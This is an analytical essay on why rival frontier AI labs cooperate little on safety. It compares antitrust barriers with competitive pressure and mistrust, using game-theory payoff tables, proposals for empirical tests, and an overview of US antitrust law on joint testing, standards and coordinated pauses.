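# Why rival AI labs cooperate so little on safety: legal barriers, mistrust and competition

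## Frontier labs, safety cooperation and the two explanations

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counts Elon Musk's SpaceXAI among the four biggest. The leaders of these companies say that advanced AI could do great harm and that they want to work together to prevent it, but they do so only in part. Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023 for joint work on safety. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any startup.

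Observers give two explanations for why AI labs cooperate so little on safety. The first is that rules against collusion, and the lawsuits that follow from them, make joint action risky for the companies. The second is that the labs distrust each other and fear falling behind. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies.

### What the labs compete for

Besides customers, the labs compete for the researchers, computing power and investors' money they need to build their next models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points to rising pay packages, including one of more than $200 million that Meta used to hire one person from Apple. Anthropic and OpenAI have been heading for stock-market listings that could break records, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), although OpenAI has said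 it will not go public this year.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why being first helps AI companies. The first company to market can keep its methods secret for a while, win customers who then find it costly to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent before its rivals. Staying ahead is valuable every year, even if the race has no finish line. They add that a first-mover advantage does not always exist, a caveat that people who cite the paper tend to omit. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and where these benefits outweigh those of being first, companies have less reason to hurry.

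Where moving faster does give a lab an advantage, the result can be race dynamics, in which each lab speeds up or spends less on safety because it expects its rivals to do so. If one lab shortens its safety testing to release a month earlier, its expected place in the race improves and every other lab's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to shorten their testing too. In the worst case, this goes on until winning is barely worth the risk to the winner. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain from being early, avoid this because regulation, liability and market forces already make unsafe products costly for them. These pressures maintain a minimum level of safety that AI lacked when Askell and colleagues wrote.

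### Forms of cooperation, and what each one costs

Safety cooperation is any joint action by two or more labs meant to reduce the dangers of AI. The table lists its forms roughly from least to most demanding. It draws on the list in Felstead, with ordinary publication added at the top.

| Form | What the labs do | What a lab gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | Each lab releases safety techniques for anyone to use. | It loses its head start on those techniques, though it chooses which ones to release. |
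| Testing each other's models | Each lab runs safety tests on a rival's model. | It lets a competitor find and document its product's flaws. |
| Sharing incidents | Labs tell each other about failures and near misses. | It hands over embarrassing facts that may reach customers, regulators or courts. |
| Exchanging unpublished research | Labs pass on evaluation metrics and alignment methods (ways of making a model behave as intended) before publication. | It loses secrecy over work that may also help a rival build a better product. |
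| Pooling computing power | Labs share chips and data centres for safety work. | It loses capacity that it could have used to train or sell its own models. |
| Common standards | Labs adopt the same safety tests and thresholds. | It loses the freedom to release a model that falls short of them. |
| Coordinated pause | Several labs stop some development until stated conditions are met. | It loses time, and possibly its lead. |

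The order is only rough, because a lab gives up less by adopting a vaguely worded standard than by sharing a frank account of a serious incident. The first four forms in the table also differ in kind from the standards and pauses at the bottom. They move information from one lab to another, while standards and pauses restrict what a lab may build or sell.

Fear of legal trouble and competition can both explain the same decision. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already on the market. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the labs may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators. Reluctance to show a competitor an upcoming model would have had the same effect.

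### The legal explanation

A legal barrier is a burden or risk that the law attaches to cooperating. The main one is antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States), which prohibits agreements and conduct that restrict competition. Others are damages suits, forced disclosure of internal documents and the loss of trade secrets.

The strongest statement of this view is Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which calls antitrust fears "currently a central factor deterring AI developers" from joint work on risk. Its case rests on how companies make decisions. A researcher finds a weakness that probably affects a rival's model too and wants to call a counterpart there. The company's lawyers cannot quickly say whether the call is legal, because that depends on the details. The researcher does not have time to wait for a proper review, so nobody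 makes the call. The article's main example is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. US labs accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models on an industrial scale. All of the US labs would gain from stopping this, yet they have not mounted a joint defence.

This account can hold even if the cooperation is legal. Felstead argues that most safety collaborations might well survive a court challenge, but that the uncertainty still deters companies. A lab that goes ahead risks years of litigation and triple damages, while much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people outside the company. The *Just Security* article is not neutral, since its writers developed a legislative proposal on the subject, but it grants that "competitive pressures and personal rivalries" may also limit how far the labs will go.

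### Mistrust and competitive pressure

The other explanation is that competition and mistrust would discourage labs from cooperating even without legal barriers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 accepting that no lab can slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

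That reading conflates mistrust with competitive pressure. Mistrust is a lab's doubt that another lab will keep its side of an arrangement. Competitive pressure is the loss a lab expects from slowing down or revealing something while rivals press on, and it can persist even when labs trust each other completely. Two labs may both keep their promise to wait and still lose customers to a third that never signed. Or a lab may share a safety method with a partner who breaks no promise but uses the method to build a better product.

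A small numerical example makes the difference exact. Labs A and B have each finished a new model, and each can either hold it back for six months of safety work or release it now. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number is better for the lab that receives it.

| Lab A | Lab B | Strong competitive pressure (A's payoff, B's payoff) | Weaker competitive pressure (A's payoff, B's payoff) |
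|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Holds back | Presses on | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Presses on | Holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Presses on | Presses on | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first case is strong competitive pressure. If B holds back, A gets 3 points by holding back and 4 by pressing on. If B presses on, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by pressing on. A does one point better by pressing on, whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both press on and get 1 point each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. A's trust in B makes no difference here, because A would press on even if it were certain that B would hold back.

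When competitive pressure is weaker, a lab that presses on alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a disaster caused by its hasty release would hurt it as well. The other payoffs are unchanged. Now A does best by holding back if B holds back, and by pressing on if B presses on. This is a trust dilemma, and what A should do depends on what it expects of B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back earns A an average of 3*p*, and pressing on earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. If being left behind earned A −2 instead of 0, *p* would have to exceed three quarters. Competitive pressure therefore makes mistrust more damaging, because a lab that stands to lose more from a broken promise needs more trust before it will rely on one.

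Both cases are collective action problems, in which all would be better off if all cooperated but each believes that it is in its own interest not to. Askell and colleagues define the term by what each party expects the others to do, so that it covers the second case too. They name five conditions that make cooperation more likely, which correspond to values in the table. High trust is a high *p*, low exposure means that the 0 is not much worse than the 1, and low advantage means that the payoff for pressing on alone is small. The other two are a large shared gain from cooperating (the 3) and a large shared loss when nobody does (a lower 1). They also point out that some collective action problems are good for the public, such as price wars, which antitrust law exists in part to keep companies from escaping. A court reviewing an agreement between labs has to decide whether it resolves a problem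 of that kind or one that harms the public.

Writers disagree about which payoffs describe AI. Their examples mostly concern states, but the same structure applies to companies. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build AI far beyond human ability is a trust dilemma, because the danger makes winning alone unattractive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) interprets the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes its premises. The table also covers only a single round, whereas real labs watch and respond to each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model such a contest and find that two firms interested only in profit will sometimes slow down without government involvement if the danger is great enough. Restraint becomes harder to sustain when each firm can hide its progress for a time.

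### Why the answer matters

Legal barriers can be added to the same table. Suppose a joint decision to hold back exposes each lab to an expected legal cost of 1.5, which lowers the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 1.5. Under weaker competitive pressure, pressing on alone has a payoff of 2, so even labs that trust each other completely would not cooperate. Removing the legal cost makes cooperation possible again. Under strong competitive pressure, removing it would not produce cooperation, because pressing on alone has a payoff of 4, which is still more than the restored 3.

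If law is the main obstacle, the remedy is an antitrust exemption, or at least official guidance on what is allowed. An exemption, which the press also calls a waiver or carve-out, is a statute or official act that shields defined conduct from antitrust law. Members of both parties introduced an exemption bill in Congress in July 2026, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to attach a narrow exemption to the annual defence legislation. The labs have asked for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse.

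If legal barriers are not the main reason labs cooperate so little, an antitrust exemption would weaken the rules against collusion in an industry with few leading firms and do little for safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of short answers from unnamed antitrust experts, raises this worry. One expert recalls a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most of the group opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the enforcement agencies would be useful. The poll was informal and has no published count, but it suggests that even specialists who see some legal risk do not think it calls for a new statute.

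If rivalry is the main obstacle, the labs need verification, a way for one party to check that another is doing what it promised. Verification raises *p*, which is all that a trust dilemma requires. It can also help in a prisoner's dilemma if it works fast. If B sees at once that A has pressed on and does the same, A cannot stay ahead long enough to collect its 4, so the choice is between 3 each and 1 each. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, makes verification the first step of a plan to slow development and wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators the access that an employee has. The essay also describes some forms of coordination between labs as "legally challenging" and in need of government support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company need not wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, ABC News reported. Amodei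 and Altman emphasize different obstacles, but their statements are compatible because much safety work involves no agreement with a rival.

Binding rules would work under either explanation. A penalty of 2 for pressing on would turn the 4 in the table into a 2 and the 1 into a −1, making holding back the better choice whatever the other lab did. Felstead notes that such a rule would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other, but considers it the least likely reform in the near term. Until a legislature acts, labs can only make voluntary agreements, and reducing mistrust then increases their legal risk, because the commitments, checks and penalties that would let rivals rely on a pause are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that they had made an agreement.

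## What each explanation predicts and how to test it

A lab deciding whether to join a safety project with a rival weighs one benefit against three costs. It gains by joining if

*B* > *pL* + *c* + (1 − *t*)*h*

Here *B* is the project's benefit to the lab, *p* is the chance of a legal challenge and *L* is what a challenge would cost. The lab bears a competitive loss, *c*, even if its partner keeps its word. The chance that the partner does so is *t* (written *p* in the example of labs A and B), and *h* is the further loss if it does not. In the legal explanation, *pL* keeps labs from cooperating, while in the rivalry explanation, competitive pressure (*c*) and mistrust, (1 − *t*)*h*, do.

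Apart from the legal term, this rule rearranges the comparison of expected payoffs in Askell and colleagues, and the example of labs A and B fits it. Each lab gets 2 points more if both hold back than if both press on, so *B* is 2. Under weaker competitive pressure, a lab that holds back forgoes the 1 point it could have gained by pressing on alone, so *c* is 1. If its partner cheats, holding back leaves it 1 point worse off instead of 1 point better off, so *h* is 2. The rule then requires *t* to be above one half, as before. Under strong competitive pressure, *c* is 3, which is more than the whole benefit *B*.

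In this example, which uses invented numbers, a project is worth 10 to a lab. There is a 2 percent chance of a legal challenge, which would cost 200, and the competitive cost is 3. The lab thinks its partner will keep its promise with probability 0.7. A broken promise costs a further 20 in the first case and a further 60 in the second.

| Case | Legal cost | Competitive cost | Cost of mistrust | Total | Does the lab join? |
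|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case (*h* = 20) | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 | No |
| Legal risk removed | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| *t* raised to 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Second case (*h* = 60) | 4 | 3 | 18 | 25 | No |
| Legal risk removed | 0 | 3 | 18 | 21 | No |
| *t* raised to 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 | No |
| Both changes | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Yes |

In the first case both explanations are right, and either remedy works. In the second, the lab would join only if a legislature passed an exemption and an auditor made the partner more reliable. If only one of them acted, it would see no new cooperation and might conclude that it had tackled the wrong obstacle.

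Because a lab either joins or stays out, a partial reform can also have no visible effect. If official guidance halved the chance of a legal challenge in the first case to 1 percent, the total cost would still be 11, and the lab would stay out until the chance fell below half a percent. Legal risk also raises the amount of trust a lab needs. In the first case, *t* must be above 0.65 without the legal cost and above 0.85 with it. Reducing mistrust can also increase legal risk, since antitrust law may hinder the measures that build trust. If the checks that raised *t* to 0.9 also doubled the chance of a challenge, the total would stay at 13.

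The rule is crude. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate to different degrees, and that a company may neglect safety without ever having decided to. The rule also assumes that a company multiplies a small probability by a large loss (*pL*) and compares the result with the benefit. But a cautious lawyer may advise against anything whose legality is unclear, in which case the law deters cooperation more than the formula suggests.

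### Three meanings of "main obstacle"

Development economists have a similar problem when they ask what holds back a poor country's growth, because many things are usually wrong at once. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, proposed looking for the binding constraints, the ones whose removal would do most for growth. Rodrik, in *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, starts from the idea that some constraints matter more than others and that a practical strategy targets the most serious. The framework draws on the theory of the second best, according to which removing one distortion while others remain may help a lot, help a little or do harm.

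For the labs, "main obstacle" could mean the largest deterrent to cooperation, the one that is easiest to remove, or one whose removal would be enough on its own. Mistrust is the largest deterrent in both invented cases. In the first case, fixing the law is enough, and it may be easier than fixing mistrust if one statute takes less effort than putting inspectors into every lab. In the second, removing the legal risk is not enough, and better verification would be enough on its own only if it raised *t* above 0.95. *Just Security*'s description of antitrust fears as "a central factor" fits either case.

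The third meaning matters most for policy because it is about what would happen if a government changed one thing and left the rest alone. It is also the one that experiments and before-and-after comparisons can measure. Interviews and documents mostly reveal which obstacle people at the labs thought was largest.

### Rival predictions

The table shows what each explanation predicts if the obstacle it names is enough by itself to keep labs from cooperating. It separates competitive pressure from mistrust because verification affects them differently.

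| What changes | If legal barriers are the obstacle | If competitive pressure is the obstacle | If mistrust is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal risk falls | Joint work grows, above all in projects that lawyers had stopped. | Little changes. | Little changes, unless the law now also permits checks and penalties. |
| Legal risk rises | Joint work shrinks, even where it costs the labs little business. | Little changes. | Little changes, unless labs drop checks they relied on. |
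| A lab can act alone | It takes safety steps alone that it would not agree on with a rival. | It avoids costly steps alone as well. | It takes steps that are worthwhile whatever its rivals do. |
| Two projects carry equal legal risk but unequal competitive cost | Labs treat the two alike. | Labs join the one that costs them less business. | Labs treat the two alike if a broken promise would hurt equally. |
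| Verification improves | Little changes. | Little changes. | Joint work grows. |

A change in legal risk is informative only if it happens for reasons unrelated to how much the labs want to cooperate. Labs are likely to ask for an exemption when they are most worried about AI, so *B* may be rising at the same time. Joint work could grow after an exemption even if the exemption had no effect. Similarly, the events that prompt a new lawsuit may also damage relations between the labs, so joint work could shrink even if the lawsuit had no effect.

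A lab that acts alone avoids the legal risk of an agreement and doesn't need to trust a partner. Even the consumers who sued four labs in September 2026 over an alleged slowdown pact do not object to a company slowing down by itself, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). But a lab loses more ground to its rivals if it slows down alone, so one that refuses to pause alone might still agree to a joint pause. Steps that barely affect a lab's business, such as publishing safety test results, allow a better comparison. If a lab neglects those too, neither the law nor mistrust can be the reason.

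Comparing two projects with equal legal risk can show that competition matters, but not that law is unimportant. Suppose each project has a benefit of 10 for a lab, which weighs this against a legal risk of 4, mistrust of 2, and competitive harm of 2 for one project and 6 for the other. The drawbacks total 8 and 12, so the lab joins only the first project. Without the legal risk, the totals would be 4 and 8, and the lab would join both.

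This test also needs an estimate of the competitive cost, *c*, which is hard to observe. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), impatience and each lab's disregard for part of the danger it creates explain only part of how fast competing labs develop. The contest for the prize explains the rest, but the strength of that contest is an assumption, chosen so that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. A study of real projects would need an observable substitute for *c*, such as whether the labs would have to show each other unreleased models. In the model, open source slows labs to the pace they would choose together. If real labs behave the same way, *c* should be lower for work on systems that anyone can already copy than for work on other systems.

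Better verification has a clear effect only in some conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm sees its rival's progress after a delay, and a firm that breaks a promise uses that time to build a lead. Shortening the delay helps when the danger of disaster is moderate, because firms can then sustain restraint only if the delay is below a certain limit. When the danger is low, restraint is impossible however short the delay, and when it is high enough, restraint is possible with any delay. Even where a shorter delay helps, racing remains a stable outcome, because a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. If labs gave outside evaluators full access and still did not cooperate, mistrust could be the wrong explanation, or each lab could still expect the others to race.

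### Other explanations

Labs may cooperate little because they expect little benefit, which would make *B* small. Much of the benefit of safer AI goes to outsiders, and Askell and colleagues note that a company cannot lose more than it has, however much harm a catastrophe does. If this explanation is right, labs will cooperate only where they gain directly, even if they have legal cover and better verification. Their failure to mount a joint defence against distillation counts against this explanation, because they would gain directly from one.

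Disagreement about risk looks like mistrust to outsiders. A cautious lab may believe that its rival is honest and still expect it to release a model that the cautious lab would hold back. Askell and colleagues argue that such differences make cooperation harder for everyone, because the less cautious lab sees less harm in pressing on and the more cautious one expects it to do so. Verifying what each lab is doing would not resolve a disagreement about what is dangerous. Shared evidence would help, so cooperation should increase after an accident or a test result that changes minds at several labs.

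Security is another reason labs don't share safety findings. Instructions for breaking a model's safeguards are useful to attackers, and anyone who receives them may leak them. This explanation predicts that labs will also withhold such details from universities and independent testers, who are not competitors and with whom sharing carries little antitrust risk. If labs share these details freely with outsiders but not with each other, security is not the main reason.

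Finally, labs may fear a hostile government more than the law itself. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name a company. Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Such hostility raises *p*, but a company can also lose contracts or political goodwill because of it, even when its conduct is plainly lawful. If government hostility is the obstacle, cooperation should change when officials change, even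 if the statutes stay the same.

### Randomised vignettes for staff and lawyers

No published study appears to have tested these explanations against each other at frontier labs. The most direct test would be to give lab staff and company lawyers short descriptions of an imaginary joint project and vary its features at random. For example, the respondent's company and a rival would exchange accounts of serious safety failures every month. The project would have no legal protection, a favourable letter from the Justice Department or the protection of a statute. It would concern released or unreleased models, with or without an outside evaluator checking that the rival reports everything, which makes twelve versions. Respondents would say whether they would recommend joining, and the lawyers would also estimate the chance of a legal challenge.

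Each respondent reads a randomly chosen version, so a difference between the average answers measures the effect of the feature that differs. The study could also detect the situation in the second invented case, in which legal cover and verification have little effect separately but a large effect together. Lawyers and managers should answer separately, because a company may reject a project its managers like if its lawyers object.

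Getting enough answers would be difficult. A researcher needs about 385 answers for each type of legal cover, or 1,155 in all, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share who would join. If everyone judges six projects, that takes roughly 190 people, depending on how similar each person's answers are. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of Microsoft developers, invited 4,000 people and reported on 331, about 8 percent. At that rate, the vignette study would need about 2,300 invitations, and the labs have far fewer antitrust lawyers than that. Lawyers at outside firms could make up the numbers, but they do not bear the commercial cost of turning a project down.

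Comparing one lab with another would be even harder. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a survey of people who work in AI, had enough respondents from only three companies to report each company's results separately while protecting respondents' anonymity: Google DeepMind (67), Google (42) and Apple (30).

People may also answer strategically. Hanley and Rao regard the labs' request for an exemption as a ruse, and an employee who knows that the company wants one has a reason to exaggerate how much legal cover would matter. Randomisation does not remove this bias. Showing each person only one kind of legal cover would make the purpose less obvious, though it would require more people. A second survey could ask about real decisions, using joint safety projects that someone proposed but nobody carried out. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026) did this for abandoned AI projects. It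 asked practitioners which people took part in the decision and under what circumstances the organisation might reconsider. It also collected cases in which an organisation continued with a system that the respondent thought it should have dropped. However, memory is unreliable, and confidentiality agreements might keep the most informative people from answering.

### Comparing pairs of labs

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum form 15 pairs. For each pair, a researcher could record which kinds of joint work the two companies have done, how much their products overlap, how close their best models are in ability and whether they have a history of disputes. The same US antitrust statutes apply to all 15 pairs, so they alone cannot explain why some pairs cooperate more than others. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be hardest between close front-runners, because each has more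 to gain from cheating. In some pairs, one company also has a financial interest in the other's success, because Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

The main weakness is that legal risk differs between pairs. An agreement between two leading companies with similar products worries antitrust enforcers more than one between companies that hardly compete, so the closest rivals face the greatest commercial and legal risks. A finding that they cooperate least would fit both explanations. Comparing different projects within the same pair would reduce the problem, because the commercial sensitivity of the work would vary while the companies' market positions stayed the same. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and the pairs are not independent, since each company belongs to five of them. Labs may also help each other in ways that never become public.

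### Take-up after official clearance

If legal uncertainty is the obstacle, labs should readily seek any clearance available. Several experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or the FTC's advisory opinions. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing avenues already give labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. A study could record which labs apply, how long they wait for an answer, and whether the project has started a year later.

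If labs did not apply for a letter, that would be only weak evidence against the legal explanation. Applying takes time and may reveal a company's plans, and a favourable letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another doubted that today's agencies would handle the matter well. Many applications would also be ambiguous evidence, since labs would apply mostly for projects they already wanted to carry out.

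A law that gave protection without an application would avoid that last problem. If the narrow exemption that Gold described had become law, a researcher could have compared the projects it covered with similar projects it left out, at the same labs, before and after the change. A rise only in the covered projects would be good evidence that legal risk had held them back, because changes in competition or in worry about AI should affect both groups. Labs might still move effort from uncovered projects to covered ones, which would exaggerate the effect. The record of companies sharing cybersecurity information after Congress gave them legal protection is a possible precedent. If nothing changed, the exemption alone would not have been enough, as in the second invented case, where both law and mistrust hold a lab back.

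### Internal documents from litigation

People who answer surveys or make public statements know that others are watching. Internal emails, minutes and planning documents may record what a company thought when it turned a project down. A lawsuit such as *Buist v. Anthropic* could lead to their disclosure. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in that case relies on the companies' public statements, so internal documents would be new evidence. Two readers working independently could list every joint safety project mentioned in the documents, note who stopped it and classify the reason given at the time. Documents from before the labs began seeking an antitrust exemption would deserve more weight, because nobody yet had a reason to write them to support that campaign. Concern about antitrust law predates the campaign, though. Felstead cites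 a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination.

These papers would probably understate the role of law. Communications in which a company seeks legal advice are usually privileged, so the other side cannot demand them. A memo that led a company to drop a project on antitrust grounds might therefore never become public, while an email about beating a rival would. Careful employees also avoid putting legal worries in writing. When a researcher decides not to call a counterpart at another lab because approval would take too long, there may be no document recording it.

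## What antitrust law allows and forbids

The legal cost in a lab's decision, *pL*, depends largely on Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". This is the rule that applies when competitors work together, while other parts of antitrust law cover monopolies and mergers.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff must show that companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. The agreement can be unwritten, but similar behaviour alone does not prove one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a suit that alleged little more than that regional phone companies had stayed out of each other's territories. A lab may therefore delay a model because a rival has done so, as long as the two have not agreed to it.

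Courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two main ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output (to make, develop or release less) are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without weighing their benefits. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for example by producing a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have done the same. These cases are slow and expensive, and plaintiffs lose most of them.

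The Justice Department and the FTC bring civil antitrust cases, and the Justice Department can also prosecute companies and individuals. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under state law. Businesses and consumers bring most antitrust suits, according to an FTC guide that Felstead cites. If they win, they recover three times their loss plus legal fees, and a court can make any one member of the agreement pay the whole amount.

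These rules determine *L*, the cost of a challenge. If *F* is what the defence costs, *q* is the chance of losing and *D* is the plaintiffs' loss, then

*L* = *F* + 3*qD*

As an invented example, suppose the defence costs 20 and the plaintiffs lost 100. If the lab has a 60 percent chance of losing under the per se rule, *L* is 200. If that chance falls to 10 percent under the rule of reason, *L* is 50. With a 2 percent chance of a challenge in both cases, *pL* is 4 under the per se rule and 1 under the rule of reason. The real gap is probably wider, because lawyers are more likely to bring a case they expect to win.

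### The risk of each form of cooperation

Felstead thinks labs are unlikely to face serious antitrust trouble for testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or jointly developing models for safety tests. The table extends that reasoning to other forms of cooperation between leading labs. Its grades are rough judgements because no US court appears to have ruled on an AI safety agreement.

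| Form | Test a court would probably apply | What would raise the risk | Risk on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | None, if each lab decides alone | Labs agree on what to withhold | Very low |
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason | Testers learn about release dates or product plans | Low |
| Sharing incidents | Rule of reason | Reports identify customers or describe future products | Low |
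| Exchanging unpublished research | Rule of reason | Labs divide up fields of research or customers | Low to moderate |
| Pooling computing power | Rule of reason | Labs agree to use less of it for their products | Low to moderate |
| Common standards | Rule of reason if labs may ignore them | Labs promise not to release models that fail | Moderate, or high if binding |
| Coordinated pause | Possibly per se | Labs commit themselves to stop | High |

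Sharing information becomes risky when it reveals prices, strategies or customers, because rivals who know each other's plans can compete less hard even without a formal agreement. Testing a rival's released model reveals little of this information, but testing an unreleased one shows what the rival will soon sell and how good it is. Labs could reduce that risk by letting an outside evaluator run the tests and share only the safety findings.

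Some agreements would be illegal however good their purpose. Felstead gives the example of two labs that fix prices by setting a minimum for their safest models to pay for safety research. If one lab agreed to serve only businesses and the other only consumers, they would be dividing the market, even if they did it to avoid duplicating work. Careful lawyers can keep such terms out of a safety project.

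Output restrictions are harder to avoid, because many safety measures involve releasing less or releasing later. To defend against distillation, labs could exchange account details and patterns of behaviour to identify users who are copying their models. This kind of information exchange could carry a low legal risk. Just Security also discusses a stronger defence that could carry a high risk, in which labs with similar new models would all limit them to trusted partners at first. Every lab would have to take part, since a copier needs access to only one of the models. A court could treat an agreement to do this as an output restriction.

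The same problem could arise if labs wanted to give the US government more time to examine new models. An executive order asks for a voluntary 30-day review before release. A lab that offered 90 days on its own would fall behind, but if the labs agreed to offer 90 days together, the agreement would delay all their products.

### The coordinated pause

The most developed plan for a pause is the one Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it, and the other developers would stop work on similar models. They would also withhold related research. Work would resume once the developers had investigated the danger, added safeguards and met safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead finds that the legal risk differs greatly between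 them.

A voluntary pause, in which labs promise nothing and stop only because of public pressure, carries little antitrust risk because there is no agreement. But it can be unclear whether an agreement exists when executives publicly endorse each other's calls to slow down. In the consumer lawsuit that Huamani reported, the plaintiffs ask a court to treat such statements as an agreement.

A pausing agreement is a contract in which labs commit to have a third party test their models, to notify each other of failures and to stop work when a model fails. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat it as an output restriction and hold it per se illegal.

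With a shared auditor, each lab signs a separate contract with the same outside body, which tells the labs when to stop. The labs have a better argument for the rule of reason because they have no contract with each other and the auditor applies objective tests. But one lab's failed test would still reduce another lab's output. Separate contracts are also weak protection if every lab signs because it knows the others will. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among film distributors that had each dealt with the same cinema operator, knowing it had made the others the same proposal.

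The fourth version, a legal requirement to pause, raises no antitrust problem.

OpenAI's charter contains a promise that could lead to a similar problem. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but that helping a rival would presumably require the rival's consent. OpenAI expects to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", and such an agreement might be an unlawful restriction on output. The promise is also vague. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds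 within two years, but it doesn't say who would estimate that chance.

### Why an effective pause is easier to attack

In a June 2026 analysis, Felstead responded to an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted the terms of any pause to set out what would start it, what would end it and who would decide. The table shows how each of the four features Felstead names would both help a pause work and help a plaintiff challenge it.

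| Feature | Why the pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Each lab can rely on the others to stop. | It is direct evidence of an agreement. |
| Notice | Labs know when to stop and when to resume. | It shows that rivals discussed their development plans. |
| Verification | Labs can detect one that presses on. | It suggests that each lab's restraint depended on the others'. |
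| Penalties | Breaking the promise costs more than it gains. | They resemble the punishments that hold a price-fixing cartel together. |

In the rule for joining a project, these features raise *t*, the chance that a partner keeps its word, but they also raise *p*, the chance of a lawsuit, and *q*, the chance of losing it. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but rivals would have little reason to trust it.

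The problem is worst if a court applies the per se rule, because proof of the agreement then decides the case. Under the rule of reason, detailed terms could also help the labs. A pause that covers only models with a specified dangerous capability and ends when a test is passed looks less like ordinary collusion than an open-ended promise to slow down does.

Labs could also get some of the benefit of verification without an agreement. If each lab independently gave outside evaluators full access and let them publish their findings, rivals could see whether it had slowed development. This would make it harder to cheat in secret, but a lab could still press on openly whenever it liked, because it would have promised nothing.

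### Whether safety counts as a defence

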